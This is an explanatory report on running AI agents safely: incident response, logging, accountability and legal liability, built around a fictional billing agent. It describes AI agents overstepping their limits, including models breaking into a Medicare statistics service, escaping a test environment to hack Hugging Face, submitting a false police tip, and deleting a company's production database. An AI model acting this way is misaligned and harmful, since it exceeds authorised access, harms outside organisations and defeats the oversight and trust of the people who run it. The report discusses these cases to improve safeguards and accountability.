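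Learned trust can also be based on very little evidence. In one of Shukla and colleagues' examples, five approvals make Hedwig less likely to ask about changes to a file. Even if all five changes were correct, the error rate could still be as high as 45% (the 95% upper limit). Hedwig also uses other signs, such as failed tests, and developers can inspect what it has learned and revoke individual preferences.

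The billing team could safely let this kind of learning change the approval rules automatically only when it makes them stricter. If employees start denying refunds for a certain kind of customer, the software can immediately require approval for all refunds to those customers. If employees approve every refund, the software can suggest a higher limit to the support manager, who should look at the weekly checks before she signs off on it.

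## Stopping, repairing and explaining a harmful action

Suppose an update on Monday 9 November leaves the workspace number blank on every charge the billing agent's software looks up. The check for double charges compares the workspace numbers on two charges, finds both blank and treats them as a match. The agent starts refunding customers who have two workspaces and owe both payments. Wednesday's check of 20 random refunds misses the fault, but the next one, nine days after the update, turns up three wrong refunds. A search then finds 26 wrong refunds of $45 each. The company has lost $1,170, and the customers have a message wrongly telling them that they paid twice.

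The company should have a written procedure ready before this happens:

1. Suspend the refund tool and revoke the agent's credentials.
2. Copy the logs to a place where the agent can't change them, and turn off automatic deletion.
3. Search for every customer whom the same fault could have affected.
4. Restore what the company can restore, and compensate for the rest.
5. Notify the people affected. A first notice should go out once the company knows that the mistake reached someone outside, even if the search is unfinished.
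6. Correct the rule that allowed the action, test the correction, and move the agent back a stage.

### Stopping the agent

An employee should stop the agent through the software, because the model may not follow a message telling it to stop. Suspending the refund tool stops the refunds, and revoking the credentials blocks any other route that uses them. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a similar response that Anthropic automated for its own test environments. When a classifier flags an attempt to escape, the system blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

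Stopping the agent doesn't stop actions it has already scheduled, and it can leave cases unfinished. Cancellations it scheduled last week will still take effect at the end of the billing period, and some customers may have received a refund without the message explaining it. An engineer therefore needs a list of pending actions and unfinished cases.

Employees should do the repairs. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata warns that an agent can make one wrong decision and then worsen the situation by acting on it again. The billing agent might try to recover the $45 by charging a customer's card, when the company would rather write it off.

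### What the log must hold

Ordinary security logs record that a program started or a file changed, but not why an agent did it (OpenAI, 2026, *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*). OpenAI's coding agent can also export the user's requests, approval decisions, tool results, and the network connections the software allowed or blocked. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends deciding what developers and deployers should keep for investigators and what an incident report should include.

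For each action, the billing team could keep the following:

| Part of the record | What to keep |
|---|---|
| Request | The customer's message, the time it arrived and the account it concerns |
| Information used | The account details as they stood when the agent read them |
| Action | The exact tool call, including the amount, and the credential it used |
| Approval | The rule that applied, its version and the values it compared; for a human approval, the employee's name, what the screen showed and how long she took |
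| Result | The payment system's answer, the refund number and the message the customer received |
| Setup | The versions of the model, instructions and tools, and the agent's current stage |

The compared values are easy to leave out. If the log recorded only "duplicate check: passed", all 26 refunds would look correct. Including the two blank workspace numbers that the check compared would reveal the fault in minutes. The account details also need saving, because a customer may close one of her workspaces before anyone investigates.

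The team must also keep the logs long enough to find incidents that go unnoticed for months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an incident from January that the company found only in August. The company would probably never have found the incident if it had deleted its logs after 90 days. Logs full of customers' complaints also create a privacy risk, so the billing company should limit who can read them and set a date for deleting them.

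### Finding everyone affected

Starting from the three wrong refunds in the sample, the team should look for every refund in which the workspace number was blank, whether or not anyone complained. It can then search a second way, by listing all refunds that customers with more than one workspace have received since the update.

One search may not find every incident, as Anthropic learned. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The scan missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access, and the January incident was among them. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, using a simple filter to select 9.2 million for Claude to review. This search found the four known incidents again and no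 others as serious.

The billing team can copy this test by checking that its own search returns the three refunds the employee already found. If any are missing, the search is wrong. The team's search should also cost far less than a developer's. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). The company was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data.

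### The Medicare portal

One of those incidents affected Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its models accessed Australian government websites without authorisation in June, during internal training and evaluation, and apologises for its response.

The model's task was harmless. Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, reports OpenAI's explanation that the model was researching government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. It had trouble getting the figures and found a way into the non-public part of a Medicare statistics service, where it ran commands and retrieved files. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached anyone's medical records.

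Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from documents tabled in parliament. The agent broke in on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days later, but didn't email Services Australia until 10 September, 29 days after that. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent.

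Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more facts first. He said it had learned that it was better to inform people "even with partial information". He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the email, so Services Australia couldn't have relied on its own alarms for protection.

Waiting for the facts didn't make the first notice accurate either. The email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but OpenAI's later statement lists credentials among the things it retrieved. Reviewers may have found more evidence in between. A company should therefore date its notice, separate what it has confirmed from what it is still checking, and promise a correction if the facts change.

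### The false tip in Philadelphia

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour, including Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. The report doesn't name the organisations, partly at their request, but one was the Philadelphia police.

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5's job was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page was on a police site about unsolved murders. Anderson's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude filled out a form saying it might have information about one of the killings.

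Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. Anthropic says the cases it has identified of these four kinds had minimal real-world impact, which seems fair here, since the police had marked the tip as spam. But nobody at Anthropic could have known in July that the police would discard it. If a detective had taken it seriously, a notice the next day would have saved work that would already have been done by October.

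An inventory of the agent's actions would have caught this problem with less effort than a faster notice. Reading a web page is usually harmless, but submitting a form sends a message to an outsider, so it should be classed as irreversible. A program that blocked submissions would have let Claude fill out the form without sending it. Anderson reports a separate incident in which Claude submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission.

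### What carries over to a product

Both agents were working inside AI companies, not as features that customers had bought. OpenAI's agent was an experimental model that lacked the full safeguards of the company's public products. Both agents could also reach the open web. A billing agent with six narrow tools can't break into a health agency or send a tip to the police, so these cases can't be used to estimate how often it will cause harm.

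Late discovery is more likely to carry over, because it doesn't depend on unusual tools. At each company, an agent was doing many routine tasks, nobody was watching the one that went wrong, and the affected organisation had no reason to suspect an AI agent. In October, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that the company rated two of them "critical" but had not discovered or disclosed them until months later. The billing agent's customers are in much the same position as Services Australia, because a customer who receives $45 may never wonder why.

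The company should track three delays separately: from the mistake to its discovery, from discovery to the notice, and from the notice to someone reading it. Better sampling shortens only the first. The billing team could set a deadline of one working day for deciding whether to notify, starting when it confirms that a mistake reached a customer. The law or a contract may set a shorter deadline. When a mistake affects another company, an employee should contact a named person there and ask for a reply.

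### Repairing the refunds and the rule

The company had already decided to write off small mistakes, so it lets the 26 customers keep the money. It still has to correct what it told them. An employee writes to each customer that the refund was the company's mistake, that the customer may keep it, and that both workspaces will still be billed as usual. The company also notes the correction on each account, where the agent will find it next time.

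The faulty comparison was in the software, so adding "check the workspace carefully" to the agent's instructions would not fix it. Instead, the engineer changes the check so that a blank number sends the case to an employee. She then replays the 26 bad refunds, which the new check should stop, and 200 good ones, most of which it should still allow. The agent returns to the stage where an employee approves each refund, and the count of clean cases starts again because the tool has changed.

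### Who owns which decision

When something goes wrong, several people have made decisions that contributed, so saying "the billing team is responsible" doesn't help much. The company can separate five of these decisions.

| Decision | Who makes it | What that person answers for |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the rule | Support manager | Which refunds may go out without approval |
| Granting access | Security engineer | What the agent's credentials allow |
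| Approving an action | Support employee | A reasonable judgment on what the screen shows |
| Running the service | Engineering lead | Working checks, alarms, logs and off-switch |
| Accepting the remaining risk | Finance director | The losses the company expects even if everyone does their job |

The engineering lead was mainly responsible for the blank workspace numbers, because the update broke a check that had worked. The support manager's rule was sound, and no employee approved the refunds individually. The finance director had accepted that some refunds would be wrong, but had assumed that the check worked.

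In a small company, one person may fill several of these roles. But whoever wants the agent to have more freedom shouldn't be the only person to accept the risk, because then nobody has a reason to question the risk estimate.

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, voluntary guidance that its Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, gives separate responsibilities to senior decision makers, product teams, cybersecurity staff and the people who use the agent within a company. It also covers outside parties such as model developers and tool suppliers, which the five decisions above leave out. A company could use the framework to check whether it has overlooked a department or supplier, then name a person responsible for each decision. Listing only "product team" would be too broad, because the same team might set the refund limit, build the check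 and watch the alarms.

### A decision record

A short record of each standing rule lets later staff see who made it, why, and when to reconsider it. The fictional company might write this one after the 26 refunds.

| Field | Entry for 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Action | Refund one duplicate charge, up to $50 per customer per month |
| Decision | An employee approves every refund until 150 checked cases contain no errors; the agent may then issue up to ten a day alone |
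| Reason | The duplicate check accepted blank workspace numbers, which led to 26 wrong refunds |
| Correction | A blank number now sends the case to an employee |
| Evidence | The new check stopped all 26 and allowed 194 of 200 past refunds known to be correct |
| Known weakness | The check can't detect a workspace number that is present but wrong |
| Loss accepted | Up to $80 a week if the agent returns to issuing 100 refunds alone (2% wrong, at $40 each) |
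| Owner | Maria Lim, support manager |
| Risk accepted by | Tom Adeyemi, finance director |
| Who may suspend refunds | Any support employee |
| Review date | 22 February 2027, or sooner after a new model, a new tool or a refund that breaks a limit |

The entry for known weaknesses matters most if another mistake happens. If a wrong workspace number causes a loss in January, the entry will show that Lim and Adeyemi knew about the gap and judged it acceptable. They may have judged badly, but nobody can claim that the employee on duty created the risk. The record needs a person's name because when it lists only a department, nobody notices that a review date has passed. When Lim changes jobs, another named person has to take over her rules.

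### The moral crumple zone

Companies don't always trace a mistake back to the person who made the rule. In her 2019 paper *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how blame for a failure in a complex automated system can fall on the nearest human, even if that person had little control over the system. She compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the person absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

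One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, suddenly flying by hand, stalled the aircraft. The pilots made serious errors, but Elish argues that explanations centred on those errors pay too little attention to the automation that left pilots with less practice and then handed them control in an emergency.

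A support employee who approves a wrong $300 refund is in a similar position, with much less at stake. Many managers would hold her responsible because she clicked "approve", and they have good reasons. She had the power to stop the refund, the company paid her to check it, and approvals soon become meaningless if nobody answers for them. A clear rule also prevents everyone involved from blaming someone else.

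But the click alone doesn't show how much control she had. If the screen showed only "Approve refund of $300?", she couldn't have seen that the charges belonged to different workspaces. If it was her 60th request of the day and her manager counts closed cases, the company had made careful reading difficult. In Anthropic's experiment, about six in seven testers approved a clearly dangerous command. When most people would have made the same mistake, disciplining one of them won't prevent it from happening again.

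The company can use its planted mistakes to find out which situation it is in. If employees with the same workload catch 90% of planted refunds that resemble the one she missed, her miss was probably avoidable. A manager can reasonably ask her about it, though good reviewers miss some too. If they catch only 14%, the support manager should answer for relying on an approval step that doesn't work.

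This doesn't excuse an employee who approves a refund for a friend, or who sees a warning and ignores it. She is responsible for that even if the screen was poor, and the person who designed the screen is still responsible for it. Neither person's blame reduces the other's. In the two lab cases, no approver was close enough to blame, and a senior executive had to explain the Medicare breach to parliament.

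### PocketOS, party by party

What each company knew and could have prevented is a better guide to who should answer for the harm than who clicked "approve". Nobody approved the deletion of PocketOS's database, so a rule based on approval would hold no one responsible for it.

PocketOS, the customer, knew how much its rental firms depended on the data. It may not have known that a token for managing web domains could delete a database, but it could have known that its newest backup outside Railway's live volume was three months old. A recent copy with another provider would have spared the rental firms most of the disruption. PocketOS also left a live token where the agent could find it, but that mistake is common and easier to excuse.

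Cursor sold its agent product partly on its protections against destructive actions. It already knew about the bug in Plan Mode, though that bug may have played no part in this deletion. Cursor couldn't have known what the token allowed, but it could have made the agent wait for approval before contacting an outside service with a credential it had just found. OpenAI has a similar rule for its own staff's coding agents, which need approval to contact unfamiliar domains. Such a rule might still have failed at PocketOS, because Railway was the startup's regular host and its address may already have been on the approved list.

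Anthropic, the model developer, knew that Claude sometimes goes beyond what users ask, because it had published examples from its own staff a month before. It could train the model to stop more often when a credential doesn't work. But it knew nothing about this token, this volume or these backups, and training could not have guaranteed that the agent would stop.

Railway, the cloud provider, knew that its 48-hour delay covered deletions through its dashboard but not through its API. The API also didn't ask for confirmation. Railway had reason to expect agents to use that API. According to the trade-press article in the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), Railway had announced a connection for AI agents the day before the deletion. Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, responded publicly that the deletion "1000% shouldn't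 be possible", which suggests that he hadn't known about the gap.

The same article describes a failure by two vendors, Cursor and Railway. It relies heavily on the account of Crane, PocketOS's founder, who had an obvious interest in blaming the vendors, and it doesn't discuss his company's own backups. Still, Railway was in the best position to prevent the deletion, and PocketOS to limit the damage afterwards. Railway already delayed deletions made by one route and needed only to apply the same delay to a second. That would have protected all its customers, including those who had never thought about agents.

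Crane was the nearest human, but the rental firms had even less control than he did. They hadn't chosen the agent, the model or the host; they were paying PocketOS.

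## Who is legally responsible when an agent causes harm

In February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia made Air Canada pay for its chatbot's wrong advice, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. The answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused his request.

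Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it. It held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or about C$812 with interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts.

Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation. He had to show that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that it hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that he had reasonably relied on the wrong answer and lost money as a result.

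An agent that acts can harm a customer even if she never relied on anything it told her. For example, the billing agent could delete her account and her data overnight. She may then find it harder to prove what happened than Moffatt, who had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, because her only evidence would be that she can't open her account.

An agent can also bind the company to a contract. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, software can form a contract even if nobody reviewed the terms. If a billing agent offers a customer three free months, the company may therefore have to provide them.

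### Five routes to compensation

Lawyers usually distinguish between the developer, which makes the model or agent; the deployer, which offers it in a product; and the user, who gives it a task. One company can have two of these roles. PocketOS was a user of Cursor's coding agent, but its rental-firm customers would hold it responsible as the supplier of their booking software.

| Route | Whom it usually points to | What the claimant must show |
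|---|---|---|
| Contract | The deployer, which sold the service | A promise, a breach and a resulting loss |
| Negligence | Whoever was careless, which could be any of the three | A duty of care, a failure to take reasonable care, and a loss that it caused |
| Product liability | The developer, and a deployer that sells the software as its own | A defect, a kind of damage that the law covers, and a link between them |
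| Consumer law | The deployer | Unfair or misleading treatment, or a service below the legal standard |
| Data protection | The organisation that decides how the data is used, and sometimes its supplier | A breach of the data rules, damage, and a link between them |

A customer's simplest claim is usually for breach of contract. She doesn't need to find out who built the model, and she often doesn't need to prove carelessness, although some service contracts promise only reasonable care. Terms between a deployer and its vendor don't bind consumers or regulators, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, whose analysis CPI's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) summarises. The customer's own contract may limit how much she can recover, as the next section explains.

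People who have no contract with anyone involved may be able to sue for negligence. The claim could be against a developer that released an agent without adequate safeguards, a deployer that gave it too much access, or a user who told it to do something reckless. An employer normally pays for harm its employees carelessly cause at work, so a support employee who approves a wrong refund will rarely owe the customer anything herself.

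Frankfurt Kurnit warns that a practice that seems reasonable today may look negligent once industry standards are settled. Before the PocketOS case in April 2026, a hosting company might have argued that nobody expected an agent to find a stray token and delete a live database, but that argument is now much weaker.

In negligence cases, courts in England and many US states rarely award damages for purely financial loss unless the two sides had a special relationship, as Air Canada had with its customer. This limit matters a lot for software, and it puts someone an agent injures in a better position to recover damages than a stranger who only loses money.

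### Product liability and the EU's new directive

A product liability claim usually depends on whether the product was defective. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, explicitly covers software, including AI systems and software that customers use online. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive.

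The claimant must prove that a defect in the product caused damage, but doesn't have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider the effects of any ability the product has to keep learning after release. A developer can't avoid liability on the grounds that a defect arose after the sale if an update under its control caused the defect.

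Under the directive, the company that sells the scheduling software can be liable as the manufacturer of the finished product, and the company that makes its model may be liable for a defective component. Neither can use a contract to exclude this liability to the injured person.

But only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, or loss of data that isn't used for professional purposes. A parent who loses family photos could have a claim, but a clinic that loses its booking records could not, nor could a customer whose only loss was being overcharged.

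The directive doesn't apply in Great Britain, where a 1987 law based on the older directive still governs these claims. In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and courts disagree about whether software counts as a product. Florida's attorney general has used a product liability theory in a lawsuit against OpenAI, according to CPI.

### Consumer law

On 9 March 2026, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces UK consumer law, published guidance for companies like the fictional scheduling business. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) states that a business is responsible for an agent's actions in the same way as for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaks the law could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and might have to compensate consumers.

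In one of the guidance's examples, a business uses an agent to process refunds. The business should design the agent around customers' legal rights and the business's own terms, and have someone with relevant experience regularly review the agent's exchanges with customers. That person should check that decisions reflect what the customer asked for and any differences in deadlines or amounts. If the agent keeps making a mistake, the business should correct it quickly, especially when the agent deals with many people or with vulnerable customers.

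The CMA guidance calls for "a human in the loop, actively checking" the agent's decisions, but it doesn't call for approval of every refund before payment. The billing team's weekly sample would probably count as the regular review that the guidance calls for. It's less clear whether 20 refunds a week are enough, because the guidance sets no number. RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) notes that the guidance isn't legally binding, though the consumer law behind it is.

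### Data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its UK counterpart let people claim compensation for financial loss or distress if they can show that an organisation broke the rules and that this caused the harm. Claims are mainly against the controller, which decides why and how to use the data. A processor, which handles data for a controller, is liable if it breaks the duties that apply to processors or acts outside the controller's instructions.

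A deletion can count as a data breach even if nobody steals anything, because the rules also cover accidental destruction and loss. When a breach is likely to put people at risk, the controller normally has 72 hours after learning of it to tell the regulator. That deadline could arrive before the billing team finishes searching for affected customers.

The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects. The restriction still applies if an employee clicks "approve" without reading, because the human involvement has to be meaningful. A decision about a $40 refund probably isn't serious enough, but a decision to lock a self-employed person out of the software she uses for work might be.

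Regulators have begun to look at agents under these laws. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, announced on 8 October 2026 that it had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute about their agent testing. Neely (2026), in *AI agents*, quotes Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, as saying that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". Neely adds that the ICO hasn't found anyone in breach. Ireland's Data Protection Commission has also been talking to global technology companies about agents, according to its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December.

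### "The agent did it" as a defence

The ICO and the CMA belong to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), together with the financial regulator FCA and the communications regulator Ofcom. On 30 October 2026 the four published a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy*, on how existing law applies to personal AI agents, which people use to run errands for them. They hold that an agent's autonomy doesn't reduce the responsibility of the company that deploys it. In its earlier paper on agents, the DRCF also concluded that legal responsibility stays with the organisation however autonomous the agent is, and that no UK regulator will accept "my agent did it" as a defence.

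On 16 November the regulators followed the statement with a letter to ministers that covers what they expect of firms bringing personal agents to market (DRCF, 2026). The FCA also reminded firms that their obligations remain with the business and its senior managers (Professional Adviser, *FCA warning on agentic AI*, 2026). So in UK finance, a named executive, as well as the company, may have to answer for an agent.

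In the United States, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), took a similar position at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan) reports that he criticised humanlike language about agents as an attempt to shield companies from liability. Ferguson argued that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody would ask "what do we do about the tool?" The summary of an article on the speech, *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI* (Bolt, 2026), also puts accountability on the human operators.

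Ferguson's agency, the FTC, enforces a ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. Companies can learn from his remarks what the FTC may pursue, but the remarks don't give a harmed customer a new claim, because she can't sue under that law herself. By 30 September the FTC was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI labs, according to BNN Bloomberg's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

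Ferguson has been more lenient towards developers whose customers misuse a general-purpose tool. In 2024 he dissented from an FTC settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews, and under his leadership the agency later cancelled the resulting order. A company that runs its own agent shouldn't expect the same leniency, because there is no outside customer to blame.

#### What California's AB 316 changes

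Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

AB 316 stops defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm of its own accord, but it leaves the rest of the case unchanged. The claimant must still prove her claim under contract, negligence or another route. The defendant can still argue that something else caused the loss, that it couldn't have foreseen the harm, or that another party shares the blame. CPI's summary, that defendants can't argue "the AI itself caused the harm", makes the law sound broader than it is. For example, a scheduling company can't argue in a Californian court that its agent deleted an account of its own accord, but it can try to show that the customer's own staff deleted the account first.

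### The EU AI Act's duties on human oversight

The EU's AI Act sets safety rules for companies but gives a harmed person no claim for compensation. Developers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores people's credit, must build in ways for people to understand, override and stop the system. Deployers of these systems must assign oversight to people with the right training and authority. The Act mentions automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, so having people approve requests without reading them would be a poor way to comply.

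Companies originally had to follow most of these high-risk rules from 2 August 2026. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus has since pushed meaningful enforcement to 2027–2028, according to an opinion article on AIhub.

An agent that handles billing complaints isn't on the high-risk list, so those oversight duties wouldn't apply to it even then. They would apply if the company let the agent decide which customers could pay on credit. Ignoring them could also make it easier for an injured person to win a claim under the Product Liability Directive, because a court must presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the person suffered.

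### When an agent exceeds its instructions

Ferguson's comparison of an agent to a tool works best when the agent did what someone told it to do, but nobody told the PocketOS agent to delete a database. Frankfurt Kurnit expects US courts to ask whether the deployer authorised the agent's conduct. That test is ambiguous here because PocketOS never authorised the deletion but did let the agent work on a machine that held a token that could be used to delete the database.

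The CMA's comparison with an employee is stricter, because employers are often liable for employees who disobey orders while doing their jobs. But outside consumer law, an employer's liability normally depends on the employee having committed a legal wrong, and software isn't a legal person that can commit one. A court would more likely examine which permissions the company granted, how it tested the agent and what it knew. Since agents' overreach is now well documented, a company will struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen any.

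In a contract claim, it matters little whether the agent followed its instructions. A customer who paid for scheduling software and lost access to it has the same claim either way.

### Harm to a stranger

Techdirt reported in July 2026 that the Regional Court of Munich had issued a temporary injunction against Google in a case involving two publishers that had no contract with the company over its AI answers. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had confused the publishers with other companies and falsely linked them to scams. The court held Google directly responsible because it treated the summaries as Google's own content, unlike a list of links. Like the Canadian tribunal, it wouldn't separate the company from what its AI wrote. But the case concerned false statements, for which people have long been able to sue without a contract.

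Liability is harder to establish when an agent breaks into a computer system. In summer 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a badly secured test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers a person who "intentionally" accesses a computer without permission. According to Zweifel-Keegan, law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that such laws are poorly suited to agents. If nobody at a company intended its agent to enter someone else's system, the victim may not be able to prove the required intent. The victim could sue for negligence instead, but would have to show that the company owed them a duty of care, and the legal limits on recovering purely financial losses might apply.

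Intent is easier to prove when a company builds its agent to enter the system. In March 2026, a US federal court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against a shopping agent from Perplexity AI, which logged into customers' Amazon accounts at their request. The court found that the customers' permission wasn't enough without Amazon's. By June the case was before the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court.

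### Several companies and several agents

The DRCF uses the term "many hands problem" for cases where a model provider, a system provider and a deployer each contribute to one result. In a passage quoted by the law firm Wiggin, it accepts that interactions between agents and cascading errors "may make it harder to establish responsibility". For example, a customer's personal agent might ask the billing agent to "close the old workspace", the billing agent might ask a supplier's agent to do it, and the supplier's agent might delete the whole account. Each company could show that its agent passed on a reasonable request.

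Under both the GDPR and the Product Liability Directive, when several parties are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim full compensation from any one of them without having to divide the blame. That party can then recover a share from the others. The victim still has to establish that the party they sue is liable.

People harmed by an AI tool may be able to sue its supplier as well as the company using it. Job applicants have sued Workday, which sells hiring software, over alleged discrimination by its AI screening tool. A US court let their claims proceed on the theory that the tool acted as an agent of the employers using it. Workday could therefore be held directly liable, though the court hadn't decided whether the discrimination happened.

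### Proof when the defendant holds the logs

The customer can't see which account details the agent read, which rule allowed the action, or whether an employee approved it. The DRCF warns that people may find it hard to contest an agent's decision to refuse a refund or share their data. In an ordinary lawsuit in England or the United States, she can usually demand relevant records from the company, but a lawyer and a technical expert could easily cost more than the $2,000 she is claiming.

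The Product Liability Directive makes it easier for the people it covers to prove their claims. Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose the evidence it has. If the company doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can challenge either presumption.

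Data protection law also shifts part of the burden of proof. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a controller has to prove that its security measures were appropriate. A company that can't reconstruct what its agent did will find that difficult.

Ferguson said that "audit trails tell the real story", and Zweifel-Keegan concludes from the speech that companies will need tamper-proof logs of who authorised a task and which limits applied. The FTC hasn't made this a rule, but logs matter under every route to liability. A company may have to hand over a complete log as evidence against itself, but it has little to show that it took care if it kept no log.

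### Does existing law already cover agents?

Two FTC chairs from opposing administrations think existing law is largely sufficient. Lina Khan, chair under President Biden, calls for enforcement of existing laws against dangerous AI products in Common Dreams' *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'* (2026). Ferguson would consider new powers only if product liability and consumer protection law proved insufficient, and cautions against relying only on the big AI companies for advice on how to regulate them. A strong argument for this view is that software can't own money or appear in court, so the law has always had to look for a person or company behind it. *Moffatt* and the Munich case suggest that courts can do this without new legislation.

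Others see gaps in the law. Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, writes that nobody can yet say who is liable when an agent breaks into another company without instructions. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules, that experts warn US law may not cover such agents, and that Congress is drafting bills. Even regulators who insist that companies are responsible admit some limits. The ICO is raising with the government the difficulties of applying data protection law to AI model training, and has asked for evidence on agents to help it write a statutory code.

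The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to prove a causal link in negligence-type claims, but later withdrew it. This leaves a gap for claims that the Product Liability Directive doesn't cover, including most claims by businesses.

Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides have different victims in mind. A deployer's customer has a contract, and often the protection of consumer law, so she can usually bring a claim even without special rules for agents. The critics' best examples involve strangers, such as a company whose systems someone else's agent has entered. Strangers are hindered by the intent requirement in hacking law and the limits on recovering purely financial loss, and Ferguson's comparison of an agent to a tool doesn't remove either obstacle. A law that assigned responsibility in those cases would help, but it would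 make little difference to a typical billing complaint.

### One wrongful account deletion

The billing agent has no permission to delete accounts. Suppose that in March 2027 an engineer connects it to a new tool using an old administrator password. A physiotherapy clinic in Ireland asks the company to close one of the clinic's two workspaces, and the agent deletes the whole account. The clinic misses 30 appointments worth $50 each and spends $500 rebuilding its schedule, losing $2,000 in total. One patient wastes $40 on a taxi, and another misses a treatment and their injury gets worse.

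| Route | Who might claim | What helps the claim | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The clinic, against the scheduling company | The company promised a service and destroyed it | The contract may cap the damages |
| Negligence | The clinic or a patient, against the scheduling company | The agent had a password it didn't need | The taxi fare is a purely financial loss, and the injured patient must prove that the missed session made her worse |
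| Product liability | The injured patient, against the scheduling company or the model developer | She needn't prove carelessness | She must prove a defect, and the new directive may not apply |
| Consumer law | Probably nobody | A private customer could use it | The clinic is a business, and the patients bought nothing from the scheduling company |
| Data protection | Patients, against the clinic or the scheduling company | The company deleted their data outside the clinic's instructions | They must show damage from the loss of the data |

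The clinic should start with a contract claim. It asked for one workspace to be deleted and the company deleted two, so the clinic has little need to explain why the agent deleted the second. If the clinic had written "delete my account" when it meant one workspace, the company would have a much stronger defense.

The injured patient's product claim depends on timing, because the billing agent was already in use in November 2026, before the new directive applied. An update that substantially changes software can count as a new product, so her lawyer would argue that adding the deletion tool in March made the agent a new product. A claim against the model developer would be harder still, because the model's mistake did damage only after the scheduling company gave the model an administrator's password.

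Some of these answers depend on location. In England, the contract and data protection claims would be much the same, but the new directive wouldn't apply. In California, AB 316 would stop the company from arguing that the agent acted autonomously. The state's privacy law lets consumers sue over certain data breaches, but it covers theft and disclosure, so it would be of little use against a deletion.

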